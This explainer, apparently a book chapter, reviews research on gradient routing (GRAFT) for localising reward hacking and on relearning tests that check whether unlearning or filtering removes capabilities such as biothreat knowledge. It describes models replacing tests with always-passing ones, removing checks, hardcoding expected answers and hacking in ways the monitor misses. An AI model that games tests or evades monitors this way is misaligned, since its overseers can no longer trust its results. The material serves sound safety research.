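Gradient routing uses the monitor's flags without putting them into the reward. Cloud and colleagues tried this in 2024 with an agent that was supposed to reach a diamond and avoid a ghost on a 5×5 grid. The trainer could tell which one the agent had reached only if that square was under oversight, and the agent could see whether it was. When the researchers penalised ghosts under oversight and rewarded every other arrival, the agent learned to go to the ghost whenever it was closer and not under oversight. In the routed version, the agent earned the same reward for either square, but it had two expert modules, one for each square, and a gate that mixed their outputs. If the agent reached a square under oversight, training updated only the expert for that square. After training, the researchers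 set the gate to use only the diamond expert. With each square under oversight 5% of the time, this agent did about as well as the alternatives with six times as much oversight. It still walked into a ghost that lay on its shortest path to the diamond.

Ward, Hu and colleagues adapted the idea to language models in a method called GRAFT, short for Gradient Routing Adapter Fine-Tuning:

1. Freeze a pretrained model and add two adapters of equal size, the retain adapter and the forget adapter. Each is a narrow block of neurons that runs alongside the existing neurons in every layer.
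2. Switch on both adapters and let the model attempt the target tasks. The monitor flags some of the attempts.
3. Update both adapters on the unflagged attempts. On the flagged attempts, update only the forget adapter, with its gradient doubled.
4. In the same training step, switch off the forget adapter and let the model attempt tasks in an anchor environment, ideally one that offers no way to hack. Update the retain adapter on these attempts.
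5. After training, delete the forget adapter.

The anchor training addresses the problem of repair by training the model in the form that users will receive. The doubling for flagged attempts keeps the monitor from acting as a hidden penalty. An unflagged attempt updates two adapters once each, but a flagged attempt updates only one, so without the doubling it would receive half the reinforcement.

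The usual optimiser, Adam, could undo part of this. It divides each parameter's update by a running estimate of the size of its gradients, which would cancel the change in overall scale that comes from masking and doubling. GRAFT therefore calculates that estimate as if there were no routing. The type of adapter also matters. LoRA adapters separated the behaviours less well, probably because two LoRA adapters modify the same weight matrix and tend to learn the same things from unflagged attempts.

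### What the retained adapter learns from four answers

GRAFT changes the advantage formula so that the baseline is the average reward of the unflagged answers only:

advantage = (reward − average reward of unflagged answers) / standard deviation of all rewards

Flagged answers usually have high rewards. If they counted towards the baseline, most unflagged answers would fall below it, and the retain adapter would mostly learn what to avoid. Ward and colleagues found that including flagged answers in the baseline made the deployed model less stable.

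For the four answers about the banana, the baseline is (1.0 + 1.1) / 2 = 1.05 and the standard deviation is about 0.42. The last two columns show how strongly each answer pushes each adapter.

| Answer | Advantage | Retain adapter | Forget adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow | −0.12 | −0.12 | −0.12 |
| Actually yellow (flagged) | +0.12 | 0 | +0.24 |
| Indeed yellow | +0.12 | +0.12 | +0.12 |
| Actually green (flagged) | −2.26 | 0 | −4.52 |

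The retain adapter learns nothing directly from "actually", but this group pushes it towards "indeed" and away from the honest answer. The honest answer would do better in a group that also contained an unflagged wrong answer, but still not as well as "indeed". Masking alone therefore can't explain why GRAFT would remove hacks that the monitor misses.

### A number game with an editable test

Ward and colleagues tested GRAFT on Qwen3-8B, using the number game from *Countdown-Code*. In one puzzle, the model has to make 98 from 44, 19 and 35, using each number once. It receives a solution file and a test file and returns both, and it earns the full reward if the returned solution passes the returned test. The model can hack this reward by replacing the test with one that always passes, removing the check that each number appears once, or changing the puzzle to an easier one. The monitor caught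 every replaced test and nothing else.

The researchers first fine-tuned the model on examples that made it hack in 4.7% of attempts, so that it would discover hacks more consistently during reinforcement learning. Without intervention, the model learned during reinforcement learning to replace the test in most attempts. In two of the three runs, training collapsed, and the model ended up far worse at solving puzzles honestly than when it started.

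With a reward penalty, the model stopped replacing the test but removed the number check in about 26% of attempts. Changing the size of the penalty made little difference. The monitor would have reported no hacking. The researchers used only the reward and the monitor's flags to choose the best run among the alternatives to GRAFT, and they picked a penalised model that hacked in 28% of attempts.

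With GRAFT, the model replaced the test in up to 38% of attempts while both adapters were on. After the researchers deleted the forget adapter, the model hacked in an average of 1.6% of attempts across eight runs, less often than before training. It also got better at honest puzzles, by about 16 percentage points in the main results and 19 in an appendix.

Two controls help explain this. When both adapters learned from every attempt, the model solved about as many puzzles after the deletion but still hacked in roughly 22% of attempts, so the routing was necessary to remove the hacking. When the model trained only on the anchor environment, a set of ordinary programming problems, it did not learn to hack but improved only slightly at the puzzles. The model had therefore learned most of its puzzle skill in the environment where it could cheat. Removing the anchor training from GRAFT made no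 significant difference here.

The forget adapter had learned more than how to replace tests. On programming problems with a similar format and an editable test, the model with both adapters hacked in 39.6% of attempts, mostly by writing the expected answers into its solution. The model could not have practised this in the number game, which has no hidden tests. Deleting the forget adapter reduced the rate to 9.9%, close to the 11.5% before reinforcement learning. But in four of five other prompt formats, the adapter hardly changed the rate of hacking, and deleting it lowered task performance by 3 to 7 points.

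GRAFT's advantage was also less clear when only half of the puzzles rewarded hacks. All methods then performed about equally well on honest puzzles, and inoculation prompting reduced hacking as much as GRAFT did. A developer whose tasks are mostly hard to cheat on may therefore get the same result by adding a sentence to the prompt.

### Six toy tasks

Ward and colleagues trained SmolLM2, a model with 135 million parameters, on six tasks, including the colour questions. In another task, the model earned extra reward for copying a list of numbers instead of sorting it. Half of the prompts in each task offered no reward for hacking. Because the researchers tuned the tasks to make penalties fail, the results do not show how often penalties fail in practice.

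They could not find a suitable separate anchor environment for such a weak model, so they used the same task with the forget adapter off and a penalty on flagged answers. They generated 128 answers this way for every 512 routed ones. The retain adapter therefore faced some of the pressure that GRAFT is meant to avoid, but much less than in ordinary training with a penalty.

Using penalties or discarding flagged answers nearly eliminated the hacks that the monitor could detect but left high rates of the ones it couldn't. GRAFT left less hacking than any other method, and the model still improved at the tasks. While both adapters were on, the model used both types of hacks and never learned which ones the monitor would flag. The anchor training mattered much more here than in the number game. Without it, task performance fell almost to zero in two of the six tasks and below the original model's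 in one other.

The researchers then made the monitor randomly miss some of the hacks it usually caught. Even when the monitor flagged only a tenth of those hacks, GRAFT often reduced hacking substantially. GRAFT left less hacking than penalties did at every detection rate tested, but it often did worse at the intended task.

### Learning from recorded attempts

In a larger test, Ward and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on recordings of more advanced models working through coding tasks in many steps. Half of the recordings contained reward hacking, and the researchers labelled a random fifth of the recordings with hacking. This left hacking in about 44% of the unlabelled recordings. The labelled recordings updated only the forget adapter, a random 1% of the unlabelled recordings served as the anchor, and the rest updated both adapters.

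They evaluated the models on 99 new tasks that a model could pass by exploiting weaknesses in the grading. In one condition, the prompt told the model to look for such weaknesses. The GRAFT model did not hack on any task. The original model hacked on roughly 30%, as did a model trained only on honest recordings. The model trained on honest recordings solved about as many tasks honestly as the GRAFT model did. Without routing, the hacking rate was about 80%.

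Each of these results comes from a single training run, and a model that hacks 3% of the time would have about a 5% chance of showing no hacks in 99 tasks. Without the special prompt, the advantage also largely disappeared. Most methods hacked on fewer than about 5% of tasks, and the version without routing solved more tasks honestly than GRAFT did.

The result with the special prompt is also a case of suppression. The base model's weights were frozen, and the original model hacked on about 30% of the tasks. With the forget adapter removed, only the retain adapter could have reduced that rate to zero, by overriding a tendency the base model still had. The researchers acknowledge that this is not obviously an improvement, because the model was ignoring an explicit instruction. A company looking for weaknesses in its own grading software would need a model that follows that instruction.

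### Three possible explanations

The retain adapter could avoid learning unflagged hacks if the model rarely produced them, or if each one changed the adapter very little. Ward and colleagues suggest three mechanisms.

One explanation is that flagged hacks keep the model from exploring other hacks. Once the model has learned to replace the test in the number game, removing the number check earns nothing extra, so training doesn't favour switching. A penalty reduces the reward for replacing the test, which makes removing the number check an attractive alternative. This explains the 8-billion-parameter result well, since the unflagged hacks never became common during training. But it can't explain the result with recorded attempts, which were fixed in advance, or the toy tasks in which the model produced unflagged hacks throughout training.

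Inoculation is another possible mechanism. The forget adapter may supply the hack during training, as the inoculation adapters of Riché and colleagues do, except that it learns the hack during that same training. Suppose it learns from "actually" to favour filler words in general and raises the probability of the "indeed" answer from 5% to 90%. In a simple choice between answers, the update from producing an answer with probability p is proportional to 1 − p, so the update from each "indeed" would be about a tenth as large as before. However, the model would also produce that answer more often, so the small updates could add up.

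The third is absorption, in which the forget adapter takes a larger share of each update because it already has features for hacking. The evidence for this is weak. GRAFT did better than a frozen inoculation adapter in the test with recorded attempts, which suggests that inoculation by a fixed adapter is not the whole explanation. However, that comparison used only one run per method. In exploratory experiments on toy tasks, gradient sizes did not separate clearly by adapter, unlike in the pretraining work of Shilov and colleagues.

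Why GRAFT works affects when it can be trusted. If it works mainly by limiting exploration, it could fail on a task where an unflagged hack earns more reward than the flagged ones, because switching to it would increase the model's reward. Absorption and inoculation could still help in that case, but only if the flagged and unflagged hacks had enough in common.

### Where the method fails

The method can fail when the monitor catches the wrong hacks. In a toy task about adding numbers, the model could earn the same bonus for any of four filler words, but the monitor caught only "indeed". When Ward and colleagues made the monitor miss "indeed" and catch the other three, the GRAFT model hacked at a rate of about 60%. The same reversal did little harm in two other tasks, which they attribute to the monitor still catching a substantial share of the hacks. That share can't be the only factor,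 because GRAFT also worked on the colour questions, where the monitor missed "indeed" and could initially catch only about a fifth of the hacks. A developer therefore can't predict from the monitor alone whether the method will prevent the hacks the monitor misses.

GRAFT can also fail to teach the intended task. Unflagged honest attempts update both adapters, so some of what the model learns from them may be lost when the forget adapter is removed. In other cases, the model stops making honest attempts. In a harder version of the sorting task, the researchers removed an instruction that had marked the prompts where copying earned nothing. The model then copied the list on every prompt, so training had no sorted lists to reinforce. GRAFT could not correct this because it leaves the reward unchanged. Penalties did slightly better because they made sorting worthwhile on more prompts.

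Stopping training too early is another risk. In some toy tasks, the deployed version's hacking fell only after the reward had stopped rising. A developer who ended training when the reward levelled off could delete the forget adapter before the behaviours had separated. The model is therefore worth testing regularly with that adapter switched off.

### Choosing between routing and a penalty

A penalty is the better choice if the monitor has few consistent blind spots, because it usually teaches the intended task better. Routing is more attractive if the monitor reliably recognises some hacks but probably misses related ones. A developer with several monitors can use some for penalties and others for routing. The toy experiments used a single monitor for both, applying the penalty only in the anchor training.

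Routing also needs an anchor environment where hacks do not earn reward, because in reinforcement learning any hack that is rewarded there trains the retain adapter directly and can become more common. Ward and colleagues suggest using easier tasks that a developer can check for loopholes. A few hacks in the anchor data do less harm in fine-tuning on recorded attempts, because the model's behaviour does not change the data it trains on next.

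Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) describe their experiments in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* as limited to "small models and simple monitors". Their reinforcement learning monitors followed fixed rules. A company would probably use a language model as the judge, and that model's mistakes could interact with routing differently. The reinforcement learning experiments also covered only tasks that the model completes in one response. In a long task, an otherwise honest solution might contain one small hack. If the monitor flagged the whole attempt, what the model learned from the useful steps would also go into the adapter that the developer plans to delete.

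## Testing whether a capability is absent or only suppressed

A low exam score doesn't show whether a model lacks a capability or only fails to express it. To find out, researchers fine-tune the model on forget data and measure how fast the capability comes back, which is called a relearning test. Relearning usually takes few examples if the knowledge is still in the weights, because fine-tuning only has to restore its effect on the output, whereas a model without the knowledge has to learn it from the examples.

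These tests grew out of research on unlearning, which tries to remove knowledge from a model that already has it. Unlearning methods have mostly done badly on these tests.

### Recovering some facts by training on others

If a model answers virology questions after fine-tuning on virology papers, it may have recovered old knowledge or learned the answers from the papers, so a simple relearning test is ambiguous. Deeb and Roger (2024) avoided this ambiguity in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* by testing the model on facts that were not in the fine-tuning data.

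In one experiment, researchers chose facts that give no clue to one another, such as the years of unrelated historical events. They applied unlearning to all of the facts, then fine-tuned the model on four-fifths of them and tested it on the rest. The year of a treaty doesn't help anyone guess the year of an earthquake, so a model that regains the earthquake's year after training on the other facts must have kept it through unlearning.

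The test rests on a strict definition of removal. Let Y be the answer to a question, θ the weights before unlearning and U(θ) the weights afterwards. Unlearning has removed the answer only if:

I(U(θ), Y) = 0

Here I is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. For example, the World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If it had been founded in 1949 instead, the weights of a model that had fully unlearned the date should be the same, apart from the randomness of training. The definition works only for facts that nobody could work out from general knowledge.

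Deeb and Roger applied three unlearning methods to the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. One raised the model's loss on the data to be forgotten while keeping it low on the data to be retained, and another trained the model on wrong answers. The third, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), disrupted the model's activations on texts to be forgotten and held them steady on other texts. They set the strength of each method so that accuracy on the data to be retained fell by at most 5% of its original value.

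They then calculated a recovery rate by dividing the unlearned model's accuracy on the held-out facts after fine-tuning by the original model's accuracy after the same fine-tuning. If the unlearned model reaches 53% and the original 60%, the recovery rate is 88%. For knowledge from pretraining, every method had a recovery rate of at least 88%. This measure somewhat overstates recovery, because guessing among four options already gives 25% accuracy. In the example, the unlearned model has regained 28 of the 35 points above guessing, or 80%.

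As a control, Deeb and Roger invented people with random years of birth. A model that had never seen these people was fine-tuned on some of the birth years and then got at most 31.2% of the held-out ones right, so learning some of these facts barely helps with the rest.

Other evaluations can greatly overstate how well an unlearning method works if they test it on facts from a recent fine-tuning run instead of knowledge from pretraining. When the researchers fine-tuned the model on the invented birth years and then applied unlearning, two of the methods had recovery rates below 35%, although RMU's stayed high. The researchers suspect that fine-tuning makes fairly superficial changes, which are easier to reverse.

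A model that passes this test could still have the knowledge. If a method suppressed each fact in a separate part of the network, training on some facts might not bring back the others.

### Unlearning methods since 2024

Newer results show little improvement. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues compared their filtered models with circuit breaking, which trains a model so that its activations on harmful text no longer resemble the original ones. They also tried a version that perturbs the activations during this training to bring out the unwanted answers, so that the model learns to resist such attacks. Before tampering, both versions suppressed biology knowledge about as well as filtering did. Fine-tuning then undid the suppression, even on Wikipedia text unrelated to biothreats.

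Shilov and colleagues (2025) found the same with RMU, and Roland and colleagues (2026) found it with MaxEnt, which trains the model to be as uncertain as possible about the next token in forget data. After a short fine-tuning run, both models returned to or near the level of a model trained on all the data.

In all three studies, the researchers compared unlearning with their own method, and they may have put less effort into making unlearning work. Roland's team did tune MaxEnt separately for each combination of subjects they wanted to remove. But the studies tested only a few of the available unlearning methods, so the results don't rule out a more durable one.

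### Comparing with a model that never saw the data

Deeb and Roger's test requires independent facts, so it doesn't work for a skill such as coding, where practice on some problems helps with others. For skills, and for interconnected subjects such as virology, a developer has to use the simple relearning test and find a baseline to compare the result with.

The best comparison is a model of the same size trained on the same data minus the forget data. Suppose a treated model relearns virology after 300 steps of fine-tuning. If the comparison model, which never saw virology, also needs about 300 steps, the treated model had retained little of the knowledge. If the comparison model needs 3,000, the treated model had a large head start. Deeb and Roger point out that without this comparison, nobody can tell from the relearning time whether the knowledge was suppressed or removed.

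The fine-tuning data should cover the same subject as the forget data but share no documents with the final test. The tester should try several learning rates, because a badly tuned attack makes removal look more durable than it is. Deeb and Roger tested a defence designed to make fine-tuning harder. After an extensive search over learning rates and training lengths, they recovered as much as they did by fine-tuning the original model.

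Testers commonly define recovery in one of two ways. They can keep training the model until it matches one trained on all the data, then report how many tokens this took. Or they can fix a training budget and report the best performance the model reaches within it, which takes less compute but doesn't show what a larger budget would achieve.

Roland and colleagues fine-tuned each of their small story models for 75 steps on 128 passages from each removed topic. As before, the table gives performance as the point in training at which an ordinary model reached the same level.

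| Method | General stories | Removed topics, before fine-tuning | Removed topics, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 96% | 78% | 87% |
| GRAM, modules deleted | 94% | 77% | 86% |
| LoRA, adapters removed | 84% | 69% | 77% |
| MaxEnt | 96% | 84% | 98% |
| DEMix, experts removed | 25% | 26% | 30% |

The filtered model was never trained on the removed topics, yet it improved by 9 points, so an improvement of that size is not evidence of hidden knowledge. GRAM improved by the same amount. MaxEnt improved by 14 points and ended almost level with a model trained on all the data.

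The test also detects knowledge that routing failed to keep out of the shared weights. In GRAM, fine-tuning brought the removed topics back to 97% when the shared weights had learned from every passage on the special topics, and to 78% when they had learned from none of those passages.

This baseline is expensive for a large model because it requires a second pretraining run. A developer who adopted routing to avoid training several models will probably have to make the comparison on a smaller model and assume that the result holds for the large one.

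### When a weak model looks safe

DEMix has the best final figure in the table. It barely recovered the removed topics, but it was also very poor at general stories. A model that has trouble learning anything will also relearn a dangerous subject slowly, but nobody would want to deploy it. The low figures for LoRA may partly have the same cause.

General weakness also explains an apparent advantage of the first gradient-routed language model. After Cloud and colleagues fine-tuned it on 64 woodland stories, it remained worse at such stories than a model treated with RMU, but it was also worse at other stories. Once they corrected for this, the two methods were equally robust when every woodland story had a label, and filtering was more robust than either. Combining routing with RMU gave more protection than either method alone.

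In a longer test, Shilov and colleagues fine-tuned each of their Wikipedia models on an equal mixture of biology and other text until it predicted biology as well as a model trained on all of Wikipedia. Each step contained about 260,000 biology tokens. The last column compares the total biology tokens used in fine-tuning with the roughly 137 million in the original dataset.

| Method | Steps to recover | Biology tokens used | Share of the original biology data |
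|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million | 9% |
| Narrow filter (biology removed) | 325 | 85 million | 62% |
| Broad filter (related subjects also removed) | 350 | 92 million | 67% |
| Selective Gradient Masking | 350 | 92 million | 67% |

The masked model needed seven times as much biology text as the RMU model, and the same amount as the model trained with the broad filter. The filtered and masked models needed well over half the amount of biology text in the original dataset, as one would expect if they were mostly learning the subject from scratch.

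The masked model was somewhat worse at general subjects than the two filtered models, so Shilov's team checked whether this explained its slow recovery. They repeated the fine-tuning on earlier checkpoints of the filtered models, from steps 8,500 and 8,000 of a 9,689-step run, which were slightly worse at general subjects than the finished masked model. The masked model recovered biology in about as many steps as the narrow-filter model, and it remained worse at biology than the broad-filter model for roughly the first 100 steps.

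The masked model therefore resists relearning about as well as a filtered model of similar general ability. Its 25-step lead over the narrow-filter model in the table may come from its weaker general ability. At the start of fine-tuning, it improved faster than the narrow-filter model until the two curves met. Shilov and colleagues take this early improvement as a sign that the method had removed some of the biology knowledge only superficially.

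A high average loss can also mislead because a few badly predicted tokens can cause it. If a model has a loss of 2 on 99 tokens and 102 on one token, its average loss is 3, the same as if every token had a loss of 3, even though it still predicts nearly all of the text well. Shilov's team guarded against this by adjusting the output before measuring the loss and by checking that the loss had risen across biology words generally.

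### Filtered models under 10,000 steps of fine-tuning

Multiple-choice exams have a related problem, because a model can get answers right without knowing the subject. O'Brien and colleagues tested their models on WMDP-Bio, a public set of four-option questions used as a proxy for knowledge of biological threats. They found that always choosing the longest option gives 46% accuracy. Three other language models all answered the same 405 questions correctly when shown only the options. The researchers separated out these questions and reported results on the remaining 868.

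| Model | All questions | Answerable from the options alone | Remaining questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 52.8% | 73.3% | 43.2% |
| Stricter filter | 39.9% | 49.1% | 34.7% |
| Gentler filter | 41.2% | 56.8% | 33.9% |

Guessing would give 25%, so the filtered models still did somewhat better than chance on the remaining questions. In another version of the test, the researchers hid the options and checked which answer the model gave the highest probability. The filtered models then scored at about chance, while the unfiltered one scored 36.3%. To check whether filtering had merely left the models unfamiliar with exams, the researchers trained the unfiltered model and one filtered model on nearly 100,000 other multiple-choice items, and both improved by about 2 points.

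O'Brien's team attacked the models by training them on papers about biothreat-related subjects, which the filtered models had not seen. Each run made two passes through the papers, for a total of 305 million tokens. The team ran the attack four times on each model, twice updating all the weights and twice training LoRA adapters. Of the ten earlier studies they list, the longest attack had 3,000 steps and the others had fewer than 1,600.

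The filtered models were more than ten times as resistant to this fine-tuning as the circuit-breaking models. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text did not improve their biothreat knowledge. The result is strong evidence that filtering did more than hide the knowledge.

The result is weaker evidence about how a dangerous model would behave. The unfiltered model scored only 18 points above guessing on the harder multiple-choice questions, so there was little knowledge to remove or recover. The models also had no instruction training, and the exam tests factual recall rather than the ability to plan or carry out laboratory work. The whole attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, so many people with suitable data could run it.

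O'Brien's team optimised small changes to a model's activations so that it would answer a set of practice questions correctly. This attack was surprisingly effective against filtered models on multiple-choice questions but failed when the options were hidden. The team suspect that it taught the models general tricks for choosing between options. A developer who tested only with multiple-choice questions might have concluded that the knowledge was still there.

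The researchers also tried to strengthen the filter by teaching the models false biology. They had a language model rewrite the papers with incorrect details and added the false versions to the final phase of training. These slightly slowed relearning on multiple-choice questions but often raised the models' scores on other tests. The researchers suspect that the false papers made the models more familiar with biology in general, and so better at guessing.

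### How the attack budget affects the result

A short relearning test can detect suppression that is easily reversed, but it provides little evidence about what a determined attacker could recover. Cloud and colleagues used only 20 training steps on two documents when they tried to restore virology knowledge to their 0.7-billion-parameter model. The loss on biology papers remained elevated afterward, which is evidence that some of that knowledge was gone. Without a model trained on filtered data for comparison, however, this result doesn't show how much remained.

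In their test on real dual-use data, Roland and colleagues used 512 passages from each removed subject, or about half a million tokens. They trained each model on the passages up to 200 times over and kept the best result. They describe this as the budget of a limited adversary and expect that one with much more data or computation could partly restore the knowledge even in a filtered model.

They also report that resistance to fine-tuning improves with model size for GRAM, LoRA and filtering. Part of this trend comes from the design of the test, which kept the fine-tuning budget at half a million tokens while the training data grew with the model. That budget equaled about a fifth of the virology in the training data for the 50-million-parameter model, but about 0.2% for the 5-billion-parameter model. An attacker with a fixed supply of papers would face this disadvantage against a larger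 model, but one whose supply grew with the model might not.

Roland and colleagues note that larger models remain better at the removed subjects in absolute terms, so a large model could pass a relearning test by a wide margin and still be better at virology than a small model that failed. Developers who measure a model's absolute knowledge of a removed subject should therefore measure it again after the relearning attack.

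### Information the model can get elsewhere

A relearning test measures what is in a model's weights, but a deployed model can also use information in its prompt. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from biology paper abstracts. The questions were meant to be hard for a non-expert but trivial for anyone with the abstract. The filtered models did well when the abstract was in the prompt.

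The researchers gave the models the right passage instead of connecting them to a search engine, so this test shows what a model can do after a successful search. They also point out that a person could do such a search without the model, which limits how much the model adds. That argument is weaker if the model can find and combine many papers faster than the person could.

Adding circuit breaking to the filtered models made them worse at using the passage. Circuit breaking therefore helps protect against dangerous material in the prompt, while filtering withstands fine-tuning. But none of the defences worked when the researchers both fine-tuned the models and supplied the passage.

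A filtered model's ability to use supplied information can be an advantage for a company that keeps the model on its own servers. O'Brien et al. suggest giving trusted users access to a database of dual-use knowledge and withholding it from everyone else. The same model could serve both groups.

A model may also work out what it was never taught. Cloud and colleagues argue that general biology contains much of the knowledge needed to build biological weapons, so removing only the texts about weapons might not be enough. Relearning tests are poorly suited to detecting this. Deeb and Roger deliberately excluded facts that a model could infer, and short factual questions give a model little chance to reason out an answer. A better test would give the model a long task, with the time and tools it would have in actual use, and compare its performance with that of an unfiltered model.

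In continual learning, a deployed model keeps updating its weights, so the kind of retraining used to test for suppressed capabilities would also happen in ordinary use. Every virology paper the model learned from would act as a small relearning attack, with no fixed limit on the total amount of training. The results with Wikipedia text suggest that a model trained on filtered data could learn from unrelated material without regaining the missing subject, while a model that had only undergone circuit breaking would regain it. But developers would have to filter everything the model learned from after release as well as its original training data.

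### Relearning tests for dispositions

O'Brien and colleagues also tested whether filtering can prevent a disposition. They used two 1.7-billion-parameter chat models from Maini and colleagues, one trained on ordinary data and the other on data filtered to remove toxic and harmful text. They fine-tuned both for 1,218 steps on examples of compliance with harmful requests, then tested them on 250 new requests.

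Variants of the filtered model were only slightly more resistant than those of the ordinary one, but they were substantially more vulnerable to prompts containing several examples of harmful answers. Circuit breaking, which had failed to protect biology knowledge from fine-tuning, was effective here. These results support the team's hypothesis that filtering works better against precise knowledge than against a general readiness to comply, but the models were small and the test did not involve deception or reward hacking.

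Testing is difficult partly because dispositions are easy to teach. Betley and colleagues produced emergent misalignment in GPT-4o with 6,000 coding examples. If one short fine-tuning run can give a model a disposition it never had, a relearning test can't easily distinguish prevention from suppression. A tester would need to save the model often during fine-tuning and compare how many examples each model needs to reach a given rate of bad behaviour. The comparison should include a model saved before it was taught the disposition and one that learned the disposition and then had it trained away.

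The fine-tuning data also need to match the training that the model will later undergo. A company may continue reinforcement learning after deleting the part of the model that learned to reward hack. If hacking also earns reward on the new tasks, the model can relearn it even if no trace of the old behaviour remains. The relevant test is to resume training on such tasks without the original safeguards and see whether the model starts hacking later than a model that never had those safeguards.

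Testing only with prompts cannot show whether a capability is absent or only suppressed. Africa and Holmes searched for prompts that would bring back a trait hidden behind a new token, without changing their models' weights. Their results help predict what users might trigger by accident or on purpose, but not what would happen after a customer fine-tuned the model on company documents. A developer should therefore include ordinary fine-tuning in the tests, even when no attacker is likely to obtain the weights.
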